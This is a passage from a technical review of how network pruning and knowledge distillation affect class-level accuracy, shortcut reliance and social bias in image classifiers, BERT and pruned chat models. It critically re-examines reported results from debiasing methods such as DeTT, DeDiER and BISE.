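| SDE | – | 0 | 56.6 |

Both pruned networks are 78% accurate, but in the uneven one, missed shrews rise by 90% and missed apples and bicycles fall by 30%, because the network now predicts "shrew" less often.

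### How much distillation helped

For their main test of distillation, Blakeney and colleagues made CIFAR-100 unbalanced by keeping only 50%, 20% or 10% of the training images in 15 classes that pruning had barely affected before. They then removed 45% of the filters, with and without distillation. They tried ordinary distillation on the outputs and several methods that match internal features, including attention transfer, which trains the student to respond strongly to the same parts of an image as the teacher.

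| | Accuracy | CEV | SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 77.24 | 4,237 | 51.1 |
| With output distillation | 78.14 | 1,537 | 30.8 |
| With attention transfer | 78.10 | 1,956 | 37.0 |
| With both | 77.10 | 852 | 25.2 |

Using both reduced CEV by 80% and SDE by half, with almost the same accuracy as pruning alone. CEV averages squared changes, which makes the improvement look larger. Its square root, a more natural measure of the spread, fell by about 55%, from 65 to 29.

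Blakeney and colleagues found that a pruned network's accuracy on shrews was 76.49% after training on all the data and 29.99% after training on only a tenth of the shrews. Adding both kinds of distillation in the second case raised it to 56.24%. The drop from 76.49% to 29.99% is due to the missing shrews and doesn't show the effect of pruning, because both figures come from pruned networks. Blakeney and colleagues do not report how well an unpruned network recognised shrews after training on the reduced data. They also do not say whether the teacher had trained on the full data. If it had, distillation could have passed on what it learned from the missing images.

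Across their pruned networks, CEV was lower when the internal representations stayed closer to those of the unpruned network. They offer this similarity as the reason distillation helps. This is plausible, but CEV measures distance from the unpruned network, so a perfect copy would score zero even if that network relied on a colour shortcut.

The reverse problem matters more here, because a successful repair can look like harm when measured by CEV and SDE. If a mask halved the number of blond people that a CelebA network misses and changed none of its other answers, CEV would be 1,250 and SDE about 35.

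*Measure Twice, Cut Once*, a follow-up by Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), acknowledges part of this difficulty. They write that CEV and SDE alone cannot determine whether uneven performance comes from the algorithm or from biased data. They also used the measures on an unpruned network that classifies hair colour in CelebA, comparing its errors on men with its errors on everyone. The network was slightly more accurate on men (92.25%, against 92.12% overall) but much less likely to recognise that a man was blond, which is the familiar dataset bias of CelebA.

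### Rare classes and random variation

Later work supports the finding that pruning damages classes unevenly. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tests four pruning methods on two medical image datasets. Every method damaged rarer classes more. Random pruning did the most damage, and SNIP, which uses gradients to choose which weights to remove, did the least.

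Some of the variation between classes would appear even without pruning, though. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), fine-tuning an unpruned vision transformer changed the accuracy of individual classes by a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Removing 70% of the weights added changes of 5.7 points. Much of both figures is noise, because each class had only 50 validation images. With 90% of the weights removed, the damage was more systematic, and two pruning methods hurt largely the same classes.

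*Simon Says* does not report, as a control, the CEV of a second unpruned network trained from a different random start. That CEV would also be above zero, and without it, it is hard to say how much of the 4,237 is due to pruning.

### Pruned language models lean on shortcuts

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) studied dataset bias itself in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*. They fine-tuned BERT on the three tasks with known shortcuts described in the previous section, and gradually deleted the smallest weights as it trained. For the sentence-pair task, they used MNLI as the ordinary test and HANS as the test where word overlap is misleading. A model that always answers "follows" scores 50% on HANS.

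They summarise the results with a relative bias score. If $A_{\text{dev}}$ is accuracy on ordinary test data and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ is accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, the score is

$$F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{pruned}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT}}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{A_{\text{dev}} - A_{\text{OOD}}}{A_{\text{dev}}}.$$

A score above 1 means that the gap is wider than in the unpruned model.

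| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 84.4 | 55.5 | 1.18 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 54.7 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 83.4 | 52.8 | 1.27 |
| 70% | 81.8 | 52.2 | 1.25 |

At 60% sparsity, the model had lost less than a point on MNLI but about 70% of its advantage over chance on HANS. More than half of the drop on HANS had happened by 20% sparsity, where MNLI accuracy was slightly higher than before pruning. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads had a similar effect. The other two tasks showed smaller losses, of one to three points at 60% sparsity.

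HANS scores vary a lot between fine-tuning runs, and these are averages of only three runs. But Du and colleagues found the same pattern within MNLI, which other researchers had split into easy and hard examples based on whether a shortcut can solve them. The accuracy gap between easy and hard examples was 16.1 points at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points at 85%.

The small size of pruned models may worsen bias more than the pruning itself. Two six-layer versions of BERT with 66 million parameters, made without pruning or distillation, scored 51.6% and 52.2% on HANS. Pruned BERT scored 54.7% with about the same number of parameters. A smaller model may keep the simple rule that covers most examples and lose the more complicated rules that cover the exceptions.

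In *A Win-win Deal*, masks trained on the task slightly improved BERT on similar tests. That is also compatible with these results, because Du and colleagues chose which weights to delete by size alone.

Ordinary distillation during pruning raised the HANS score at 40% sparsity only from 54.7% to 56.2%. Du and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which also relies on the shortcut. Their method, Robust Model Compression (RMC), makes the teacher less confident on easy examples. It first prunes BERT to five sparsities and records how much the loss on each training example varies between them. The loss hardly changes on easy examples but varies widely on hard ones. Sorting the MNLI examples by this variation agreed with the existing easy and hard labels 82.8% of the time.

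RMC turns the variation into a difficulty score $d$ and replaces the teacher's probabilities $p_j$ with

$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}.$$

At $d = 1$, the hardest case, the prediction is unchanged. At $d = 0.5$, the easiest case for MNLI, a confident prediction of 95%, 4% and 1% softens to about 76%, 16% and 8%. With these targets, the pruned model reached 84.2% on MNLI and 58.6% on HANS, close to the unpruned model's 59.8% on HANS. The model kept its original reliance on word overlap, so RMC mostly prevented pruning from adding to it.

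### Image classifiers tolerate more pruning

In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found much less harm in image classifiers. They trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once, such as hair colour and big noses, and removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights. Average accuracy was 90.4% without pruning and 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed.

They measured bias amplification, the degree to which a model exaggerates an association between an attribute and a group. For an attribute $A$ that is more common among men in the training data, it is

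$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{\text{men predicted to have } A}{\text{everyone predicted to have } A} - \frac{\text{men who have } A}{\text{everyone who has } A}.$$

If men make up 75% of the people labelled as having big noses but 80% of those the model labels that way, bias amplification is 0.05.

Bias amplification changed little up to 90% sparsity, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more clearly beyond that. The unpruned networks already amplified bias, and their amplification scores explained 73% of the variation in amplification at the highest sparsities. At 99.5% sparsity, the networks were also about twice as likely to give an uncertain prediction, and they predicted the rarer value of each attribute less often.

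In networks trained on one attribute at a time, by contrast, pruning barely changed bias amplification, which was already high before pruning. For the oval-face attribute, amplification by gender was 0.15 in an unpruned single-attribute network and 0.04 in one trained on all 40 attributes. Learning many attributes together seems to give a network a richer representation, which very heavy pruning removes.

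In one experiment, Iofinova and colleagues tested dataset bias directly by adding an artificial cue, either a small yellow square or a conversion to greyscale, to 95% of the images with an attribute and 5% of those without it (ρ = 0.95). For two harder attributes, they used 65% and 35%. On test images where the cue was equally common in both classes, bias amplification was much higher than without the cue, as expected, but it rose only slightly with sparsity. Deleting small weights therefore left the shortcut in place and made the bias slightly worse, which fits the results of magnitude pruning on Biased MNIST.

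It is unclear why BERT's reliance on a shortcut grew at 20% sparsity while these classifiers remained stable up to 90%. Iofinova and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs and pruned along the way, which gave the remaining weights time to adapt, whereas Du and colleagues fine-tuned for five. The studies also used different measures. Bias amplification is based on who receives a label, so it can stay the same while accuracy on a small group falls.

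Some of the bias they found came from the classification thresholds rather than from which weights survived. A classifier predicts an attribute when its score passes a threshold, and pruning shifts the scores. When they reset each threshold so that the model predicted the attribute as often as it occurs in the validation data, bias amplification fell at every sparsity and almost vanished at sparsities up to 90%. Correcting the labels of the 5% of images on which the unpruned network was least certain also lowered average amplification by 23% at 99.5% sparsity.

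### Chat models that stop answering "unknown"

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three chat models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters and did not fine-tune them afterwards. They used 12,148 of the unanswerable BBQ questions described in the previous section, to which the right answer is "unknown". Each question offers three answers, so a model guessing at random picks the stereotyped one a third of the time.

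The table shows results for Wanda, which deletes weights whose size times typical input strength is low. The last two columns, calculated from the other columns, give the share of stereotyped answers among those that name a person, where 50% means no preference.

| | Stereotyped, unpruned | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity | "Unknown", unpruned | At 70% sparsity | Stereotyped share if a person is named, unpruned | At 70% sparsity |
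|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 92.9% | 33.7% | 92% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 60.5% | 26.5% | 71% | 55% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 79.8% | 27.0% | 74% | 52% |

Gemma's stereotyped answers increased fivefold at 70% sparsity, but it was then choosing each of the three options about a third of the time. It could no longer detect when a question had no answer, and it no longer favoured the stereotype. The other two models also moved towards random choice. Gemma's perplexity had risen from 8.9 to 67.7, so this version would be a poor language model for any purpose.

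Mistral at 50% sparsity is a more worrying case. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, yet it gave the stereotyped answer more than half the time. Since its rate of "unknown" answers fell steadily with sparsity, at least 71% of the answers that named a person must have been stereotyped. That is about the same share as before pruning, but the model answered "unknown" much less often. Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda preserves weights that are active in ordinary text and removes weights the model needs to withhold judgement.

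They call the contrast between good perplexity and high bias a "Smart Pruning Paradox", but at 50% sparsity it appears in only one of the three models. They also report that after 70% pruning, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew one. That count includes any question with at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts, so a model guessing at random on each attempt would reach 87%.

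Pruning can make bias better or worse depending on the method. When Proskurina and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, accuracy on UnQover fell from 30.10% to 17.93% with magnitude pruning and rose to 41.98% with Wanda. On BBQ, both methods lowered accuracy by about seven or eight points. They also cite earlier work by Xu and Hu in which pruning reduced toxic and stereotyped output.

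### A few neurons can matter most to small groups

Pruning might hurt minority groups because a network's performance on them depends on very few neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Waterbirds. It ranked the channels of a trained network, which it calls neurons, by the size of their weights or of the loss gradient for a group of birds, then set the top one, two or three to zero and measured the change in accuracy on the training images.

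Accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 points for birds on the wrong background and by at most 2.15 points for the others. You et al. conclude that the network memorises unusual examples in a few critical neurons, while knowledge of typical ones is spread throughout the network.

The groups differ greatly in size, so the same percentage shift can mean very different numbers of images. Waterbirds has 184 landbirds on water, so a shift of 11.96 points is 22 images. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the largest shift under the weight-size ranking was 10.72 points, or six images. A 2.15-point shift in either of the large groups would also be more than 20 images. Birds on the wrong background may simply lie closer to the boundary between the classes, where almost any disturbance changes the answer. Even on the training images, the network classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water correctly before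 pruning. Deleting random channels would help distinguish this sensitivity from memory stored in particular neurons.

On test images, removing the channels with the largest weights changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points in any group. For waterbirds on land, the deletion that affected six training images changed test accuracy by 0.3 points. You et al. take this as further evidence of memorisation, since forgetting particular training images should not affect new ones. But it also means the experiment does not explain why pruned networks do worse on minority groups once deployed.

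It does suggest a risk for targeted pruning. A mask trained with a reweighted loss may fit the few conflicting samples by keeping neurons that have memorised them. This may be partly why BISE's mask, used on its own, failed on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.995.

You et al. also used pruning to reduce the memorisation. At each epoch of fine-tuning, they made a copy of the network without its top 0.01% of neurons and trained the full network to produce features that match the copy's. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%, but it dropped to 0.04% when the copy lacked the 10% of neurons with the largest gradients. The final network keeps all its neurons, so the improvement supports pruning as a training aid more than as a way to cut out a bias.

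### What to check in a debiased subnetwork

A mask trained to remove a bias still shrinks the network, so it carries the same risks from lost capacity as pruning for size. The reweighted loss protects only the groups specified in it. On CelebA, it can keep a mask from reducing accuracy on blond men, but it does not prevent larger errors on older people, which occurred with PruSC. A useful test would therefore compare the subnetwork with the vanilla model on every class and on attributes not used in the mask search. It should report whether each group did better or worse, because CEV and SDE do not distinguish gains from losses.

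The network pruned to remove bias needs to be compared with two others. One is fine-tuned the same way but not pruned, to show how much accuracy on each group changes without pruning. The other is pruned to the same sparsity without targeting bias. If both pruned networks lose accuracy on the same groups, the harm probably comes from the reduction in size. If only the targeted network does, the mask has probably removed weights the network needed for those groups. Small groups also need enough test images that a few changed answers don't decide the result.

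Sparsity is a rough guide to which pruned networks most need checking for increased bias. BISE removed 67.6% of the parameters on CelebA, well below the level at which Iofinova and colleagues saw bias grow, while REST removed 99.95% on BFFHQ. But Iofinova and colleagues pruned individual weights, and *Simon Says* reports uneven damage after 45% of the filters were removed, so a safe level for one kind of pruning may not be safe for another.

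For classifiers, it makes sense to reset the decision thresholds of both networks before comparing them, since a shift in scores can look like a change in bias. For chat models, reports should give the rate of stereotyped answers alongside the rate of "unknown" answers and whether the remaining answers favour the stereotype. At 70% sparsity, Gemma would pass a test that measured only the last of these.

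## What does a distillation term add?

A distillation term trains a pruned network to match its teacher, so it can bring back a shortcut that the teacher uses. A teacher without the shortcut can help, but students often pick up the bias anyway from skewed training data. Nahon and colleagues cite *Self-Distilled Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), by O'Neill, Dutta and Assem, as suggesting that pruning needs a corrective distillation term. That paper uses the term to correct for accuracy lost to compression, with the unpruned network as the teacher.

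### Self-distilled pruning

*Deep Neural Compression Via Concurrent Pruning and Self-Distillation* (2021) introduced the method. The method starts from a language model fine-tuned on a task and keeps a copy as the teacher. It then deletes the smallest weights, a tenth of the parameters at a time, and trains the rest between deletions. The training loss counts fitting the true labels and matching the teacher's outputs equally.

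A fuller version also matches the last hidden layer. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, over a batch of examples, between feature $i$ of the pruned network and feature $j$ of the unpruned one, the extra term is

$$\ell_{\text{CC}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum is small when every feature still behaves as it did before pruning. The second discourages different features from carrying the same information.

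O'Neill and colleagues tested BERT on GLUE, a set of English tasks, and the multilingual model XLM-R on XGLUE, where models are trained in English and tested in other languages. The table gives average scores after pruning to 10% of BERT's weights (20% for one task) and 30% of XLM-R's.

| | Unpruned | Magnitude pruning | With output matching | With feature matching too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 84.06 | 76.48 | 78.34 | 78.90 |
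| XGLUE | 76.96 | 67.16 | 69.77 | 70.76 |

The fuller version recovered about a third of the performance lost to pruning on each benchmark. Networks trained with distillation lost more accuracy immediately after a pruning step but regained it faster.

None of these scores measures dataset bias. GLUE includes MNLI, the task on which Du and colleagues found that pruned BERT relies more on word overlap, but the MNLI score here comes from the ordinary test set, where word overlap helps predict the label. XGLUE changes the test distribution by changing the language, but it doesn't vary a bias attribute. O'Neill and colleagues also found that distillation increased the information shared by the pruned and unpruned representations. This is useful for preserving a network, but it means distillation may also preserve a bias that pruning was meant to remove.

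### How a teacher changes the target

Let $\lambda$ now be the share of the loss on distillation. At temperature 1, the label term and the distillation term together have the same gradient as ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target,

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,p^{t},$$

where $y$ puts all its weight on the true class and $p^t$ is the teacher's prediction. Suppose the image is a 7 on the background colour that usually goes with 1. A biased teacher gives "7" a probability of 0.1 and "1" the remaining 0.9. A debiased teacher does the reverse.

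| Share on distillation | Biased teacher: target for "7" | Biased teacher: target for "1" | Debiased teacher: target for "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Nine tenths | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

With the biased teacher, the wrong class overtakes the right one once the distillation term makes up more than about 56% of the loss. The student then minimises its loss on this image by following the colour.

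Reweighting can make this better or worse. Conflicting images have a weight of 90 in the reweighted loss at ρ = 0.99. If that weight multiplies the whole loss, the student's target is just as bad and counts 90 times as much. If it multiplies only the label term, the target for "7" rises from 0.19 to 0.92, even when distillation makes up nine tenths of the loss before reweighting. Anyone adding distillation to a method like BISE would have to decide whether to reweight the whole loss or only the label term, and that could matter more than the choice of $\lambda$.

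The example assumes that the teacher still gets the training image wrong. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) points out that a large teacher will probably predict all its training samples correctly. A teacher that has memorised the odd-coloured 7 gives it a target close to the label, so distillation does little harm on that image. But teachers don't always memorise their training data. The Waterbirds network of You and colleagues misclassified more than half of its training landbirds on water.

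### Learning from a biased teacher

Lukasik and colleagues found that students can copy and amplify a teacher's mistakes. Distilling an ImageNet classifier into a student of the same size raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points, compared with training without distillation. On a version of CIFAR-100 with few examples of some classes, the teacher was often confidently wrong about the difficult classes, and the student generally did worse on them than the teacher. But on the balanced CIFAR-100, distillation helped even the worst class.

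Their remedy is to trust the teacher less on classes it handles badly. The share of the loss on distillation becomes a separate number for each class $y$,

$$\alpha_y = \max\!\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{x\mid y}\Big[p^t_y(x) - \tfrac{1}{L-1}\sum_{y'\neq y} p^t_{y'}(x)\Big]\Big),$$

where $L$ is the number of classes and the average runs over held-out examples of the class. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.20%, from 0.87% with ordinary distillation and 2.33% with none.

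That works for rare classes but would do little to reduce a dataset bias. If the biased teacher from the example is certain and correct on the 99% of 7s that have the usual colour, its average margin on 7s is 0.99, because the odd-coloured ones barely affect the average. The formula would then put 99% of the loss on distillation for every 7. A useful version would need separate loss weights for aligned and conflicting samples, which requires a way to tell them apart.

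Du and colleagues did measure reliance on a shortcut, and they found that ordinary distillation did little to help pruned BERT. They argue that this is because the teacher relied on the shortcut too.

A biased teacher does not always make a student less fair, though. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared distilled students with identical networks trained without a teacher. They used data sets that include CelebA and HateXplain, a collection of hateful and ordinary posts, and measured how much the rates of positive predictions, true positives and false positives differed between groups. Distilled students were fairer by these measures, and higher temperatures helped, except extreme ones of 20 or more. At high temperatures, some students were fairer than their teachers.

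One possible reason is that a high temperature makes the teacher's mistakes less confident. In the example above, a temperature of 4 changes the teacher's probabilities from 10% and 90% to 37% and 63%. The wrong class still has the higher probability, so temperature alone would not correct the target. The fairness measures also differ from unbiased accuracy, since a network can treat groups more equally by becoming worse for the group it used to favour.

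### A debiased teacher can have a biased student

Debiasing the teacher first might seem a natural fix. Lee and Lee (2023) tried this in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, using the biased training data to distill large teachers into smaller students. The teachers were trained with Group DRO, which requires group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies. MultiNLI is the same task as MNLI, but with negation words such as "never" as the bias attribute.

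| | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.8 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| Student, ordinary training | 33.8 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 14.1 |
| Student, Group DRO, no teacher | 81.1 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 47.5 |
| Distilled, half the loss on labels | 67.9 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 46.2 |
| Distilled, teacher only | 84.9 | 84.4 | 74.0 | 51.0 |
| SimKD | 71.4 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 64.1 |
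| DeTT | 87.5 | 89.5 | 75.0 | 70.2 |

CelebA is better evidence than the drop on MultiNLI from 78.8% to 46.2% that Lee and Lee emphasise. The MultiNLI student was poor at the task, with an average accuracy of 57.5%. Even its ordinarily trained counterpart averaged only 50.7%, although O'Neill and colleagues list the same architecture, DistilBERT, at 82.2% on MultiNLI. On CelebA, the student trained with half its loss on labels averaged 95.6% but got only 62.0% of its worst group right.

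Dropping the labels helped on all four data sets, by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA. This reverses the worked example, because the teacher's outputs are now a better training target than the labels, and the label term brings the bias back. The labels are correct, but nearly all of them agree with the shortcut. If the teacher gives a blurry landbird on land only an 80% probability of being a landbird, training on the label pushes the student's probability higher, and the easiest way for the student to raise it is to use the background.

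### What transplanting the last layer contributes

Lee and Lee's own method, Debiasing by Teacher Transplanting (DeTT), gives the student the teacher's final layer, frozen. It trains the student's remaining layers to reproduce the features that this layer expects:

$$\min_{\phi_S,\,\Pi}\; \sum_i w_i\, \lVert \Pi(\phi_S(x_i)) - \phi_T(x_i) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi_S$ and $\phi_T$ are the student's and teacher's features, and $\Pi$ is a small extra module that converts between them when their sizes differ. The weight $w_i$ is higher, usually by a factor of 50, for images that a separately trained biased network misclassifies. SimKD, an earlier method, does the same without weighting the images.

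In the ablation, the transplant adds little once the conflicting samples are given more weight, even though the method is named for it and was motivated by the success of last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, the transplant without the sample weights gave 71.4%, well below ordinary teacher-only distillation at 84.9%. Adding the sample weights to ordinary distillation gave 86.3%, and adding the transplant as well gave 87.5%. On CelebA, either ingredient alone reached about 89%, and both together reached 89.5%. The gains from adding the transplant to the sample weights are close to the spread between runs, which was around a point.

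The weighting factor also needs tuning. A factor of 5 instead of 50 gave only 76.6% on Waterbirds, and on CelebA it did slightly worse than no extra weight. Lee and Lee chose the factor using validation images with group labels.

They also ran DeTT with unlabelled ImageNet photographs instead of the biased training images, without weighting any samples. Worst-group accuracy was 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA, far above that of distillation with half the loss on labels. In this second stage, the biased data could influence the student only through what the teacher had learned from them. This may be the most practical result in the paper for someone who has a debiased teacher but no way to identify conflicting samples.

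### Finding the conflicting samples during distillation

DeDiER, the method that Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues introduced in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023), finds the samples to emphasise inside the student itself. It attaches a small classifier to an early layer and looks at that classifier's mistakes. After one epoch on Waterbirds, an early layer's readout misclassified nearly all the birds on the wrong background. Mistakes alone are a crude signal, because only 10–20% of the misclassified images belong to the worst groups. Those images tend to produce the most confident mistakes, however, so DeDiER gives a misclassified sample the weight

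$$w = e^{\,b\,m^{a}},$$

where $m$ is the gap between the readout's two highest probabilities and $a$ and $b$ are settings. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, a mistake made at 90% to 10% gets a weight of about 25, and one made at 55% to 45% gets 1.5. Correctly classified samples keep a weight of 1. The weights multiply the distillation term, the label term is absent, and DeDiER recomputes the weights after every epoch.

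The student's worst-group accuracy was 89.8% on Waterbirds, 89.6% on CelebA, 78.3% on CivilComments and 78.9% on MultiNLI, close to or slightly above the teacher's. On Waterbirds, its worst group was landbirds on land, whose background matches the bird type, so the background was no longer the main source of its errors.

DeDiER's lead over DeTT on MultiNLI is uncertain. Tiwari and colleagues list DeTT at 77.9%, whereas Lee and Lee report 70.2%, though the two papers give identical scores for the other competing methods. DeDiER leads by 1 point on the first figure and by nearly 9 on the second. *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (2025) raises a separate concern, that DeDiER relies on the readout's confidence margins being accurate, and proposes another way to estimate uncertainty.

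Multiplying the distillation term makes sense only because the teacher is debiased. If the teacher were biased, DeDiER would find the images where colour is misleading and train the student to match the teacher's wrong answers on them, with the distillation term multiplied by 25.

### *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*

Lee and Lee debiased their teachers with Group DRO and, in one further experiment, with Just Train Twice. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested eight debiasing methods and ordinary training on BERT, T5, ResNet and vision-transformer models of up to five sizes, using CelebA, Waterbirds, MNLI and a set of question pairs. For each method they trained a teacher, a student without distillation, and a student distilled from the teacher. Comparing the distilled student with the teacher shows how much robustness survives distillation, and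 comparing it with the other student shows whether distillation helped.

Students were usually more biased than their teachers, especially when they were much smaller. A better teacher did not always make the student less biased. With a tiny student and ordinary training, replacing a medium teacher with a larger one widened the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy without the shortcut from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Distillation improved the student's accuracy on ordinary data, but on the text data sets it changed accuracy where the shortcut fails by no more than about a point.

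Lee and Lee's figures fit this. Averaged over their four data sets, worst-group accuracy was 73.6% for students distilled from the teacher alone and 73.1% for students debiased directly with Group DRO. Plain distillation therefore worked about as well as debiasing the student, but it used the group labels earlier, to train the teacher.

No debiasing method stood out as transferring reliably from teacher to student. Two methods use a product-of-experts loss, in which a simple model absorbs the shortcut, and they changed in similar ways after distillation. Kernel-Whitening, which is meant to disentangle the features in the representation, changed differently. Kernel-Whitening and one of the product-of-experts methods were also particularly sensitive to model size and random seed. For several methods, students scored up to five points below their teachers on text where the shortcut fails, which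 makes the drop somewhat predictable.

Cheng and colleagues propose three fixes:

- **Better data.** Train teacher and student on text filtered to weaken the shortcut, or on images with groups of equal size.
- **Smaller steps.** Distil into a slightly smaller model, then use that as the teacher for the next size down.
- **A head start.** Initialise the student with the teacher's weights, or with its first few layers if the teacher is larger.

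The table shows how far teacher and student differed, in points.

| | Ordinary data | Data without the shortcut | Reported difference in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Smaller steps | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Head start | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The last column is hard to accept because it exceeds the sum of the other two in every row. The gap is one accuracy minus the other, so it cannot differ between students and teachers by more than the two accuracy differences added together. If students are worse than teachers on both kinds of data, the gap widens by 2.2 points with plain distillation and by 3.1 with better data. The fixes do seem to make students more accurate where the shortcut fails, but it is much less clear whether they make students rely on it less.

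A pruned network gets the head start automatically, because it begins with its teacher's weights, and at moderate sparsity it is also close to the teacher in size. Both make it easier to pass on the teacher's robustness, and presumably its shortcuts too. Better data, the most effective fix, would help against the bias with or without a teacher. Cheng and colleagues mainly tested output matching, so their results are little evidence about feature matching of the kind DeTT uses.

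### The network's own earlier state

Someone who prunes a biased network rarely has a debiased teacher of the same size. If they did, they would have little reason to prune the biased network except to save computation. The teacher they do have is the network before pruning.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation*, store a language model's output probabilities, replace its large weight matrices with simpler approximations, and train the reduced model on both the stored probabilities and the actual text. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, cutting 15% of the parameters in these matrices raised perplexity from 35.87 to 682, and training then lowered it to 21.06.

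That is better than the original model, but pruning contributed almost none of the improvement. When Flouro and Chadwick ran the same training on the unpruned model, its perplexity fell to 21.80. Distillation probably didn't contribute much either. An unpruned student starts out identical to its teacher, so the distillation term has nothing to correct, apart from small effects of storing only the most likely words. That leaves the ordinary loss on the text to change the model. Distillation may well have helped to repair the pruned model, but measuring how much would require a run without it.

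Perplexity is also the wrong measure for a network pruned to remove a bias, since that network differs from the original partly because the pruning worked. On Biased MNIST at ρ = 0.997, BISE's mask raised unbiased accuracy by 24.7 points, so the two networks must give different answers on at least 24.7% of the test images. A distillation term penalizes all of these differences, including the corrected answers.

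A more promising teacher would be the subnetwork just after the mask search and before fine-tuning. The distillation term would then start at zero and grow only if fine-tuning changed the subnetwork's behaviour, so it might stop a removed shortcut from coming back. On biased data it would restrain fine-tuning only weakly, because a network that goes back to using colour changes its answers mainly on the rare conflicting images, so those images would again need to be upweighted. And where the mask is poor, as BISE's was on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.995, staying close to the masked subnetwork would prevent fine-tuning from correcting it.

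### Pruning and distillation on CivilComments

The nearest thing to a direct comparison is in De Moura Matos and colleagues' results on CivilComments.

| | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 59.6 |
| SimKD | 74.0 |
| DeTT | 75.0 |
| DeDiER | 78.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.4 |
| BISE, mask selected on validation data | 80.4 |
| BISE, selected mask and fine-tuning | 81.0 |
| BISE, last mask | 67.9 |

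BISE beats the best distillation method by 2.1 points before fine-tuning, but the networks differ in size. De Moura Matos and colleagues took the distillation scores from Tiwari and colleagues, whose student models are DistilBERTs with about 60% of BERT's parameters. BISE prunes BERT, and the selected mask removes 26% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers and pooler (the layer that summarises a text for the classifier). In Lee and Lee's experiments, Group DRO scored 1.6 points higher with BERT (78.9%) than with DistilBERT (77.3%). Model size could therefore explain most of BISE's lead.

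The methods also use different information. BISE needs a bias label for every training comment. DeTT and DeDiER need no bias labels while the student trains, but they do need a debiased teacher, and DeTT's teacher was trained with group labels. The teachers also differ in worst-group accuracy, which was 78.9% for DeTT's in Lee and Lee's experiments and 76.7% for DeDiER's.

BISE's 80.4% is the fair figure to compare with the three distillation methods, because Tiwari and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. BISE's last mask, which was not selected this way, scored 67.9%, below all three methods. It had removed 45.7% of the neurons, so selection probably helped BISE partly by stopping the pruning earlier.

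Even without these differences, the table would compare pruning with distillation, and the open question is what happens when they are combined. MRM, FFW, BISE, DCWP, PruSC and NeuronTune all select what to remove based on a bias, but none has a distillation term. Blakeney et al. and Du et al. added one to pruning and reported results with and without it, but they pruned to reduce model size. The closest distillation experiment is by You et al., who trained a full network to match the features of a copy without its most influential neurons, so the pruned network was the teacher and the network they kept was unpruned. None of these experiments isolates what distillation adds to a mask chosen to remove a bias.
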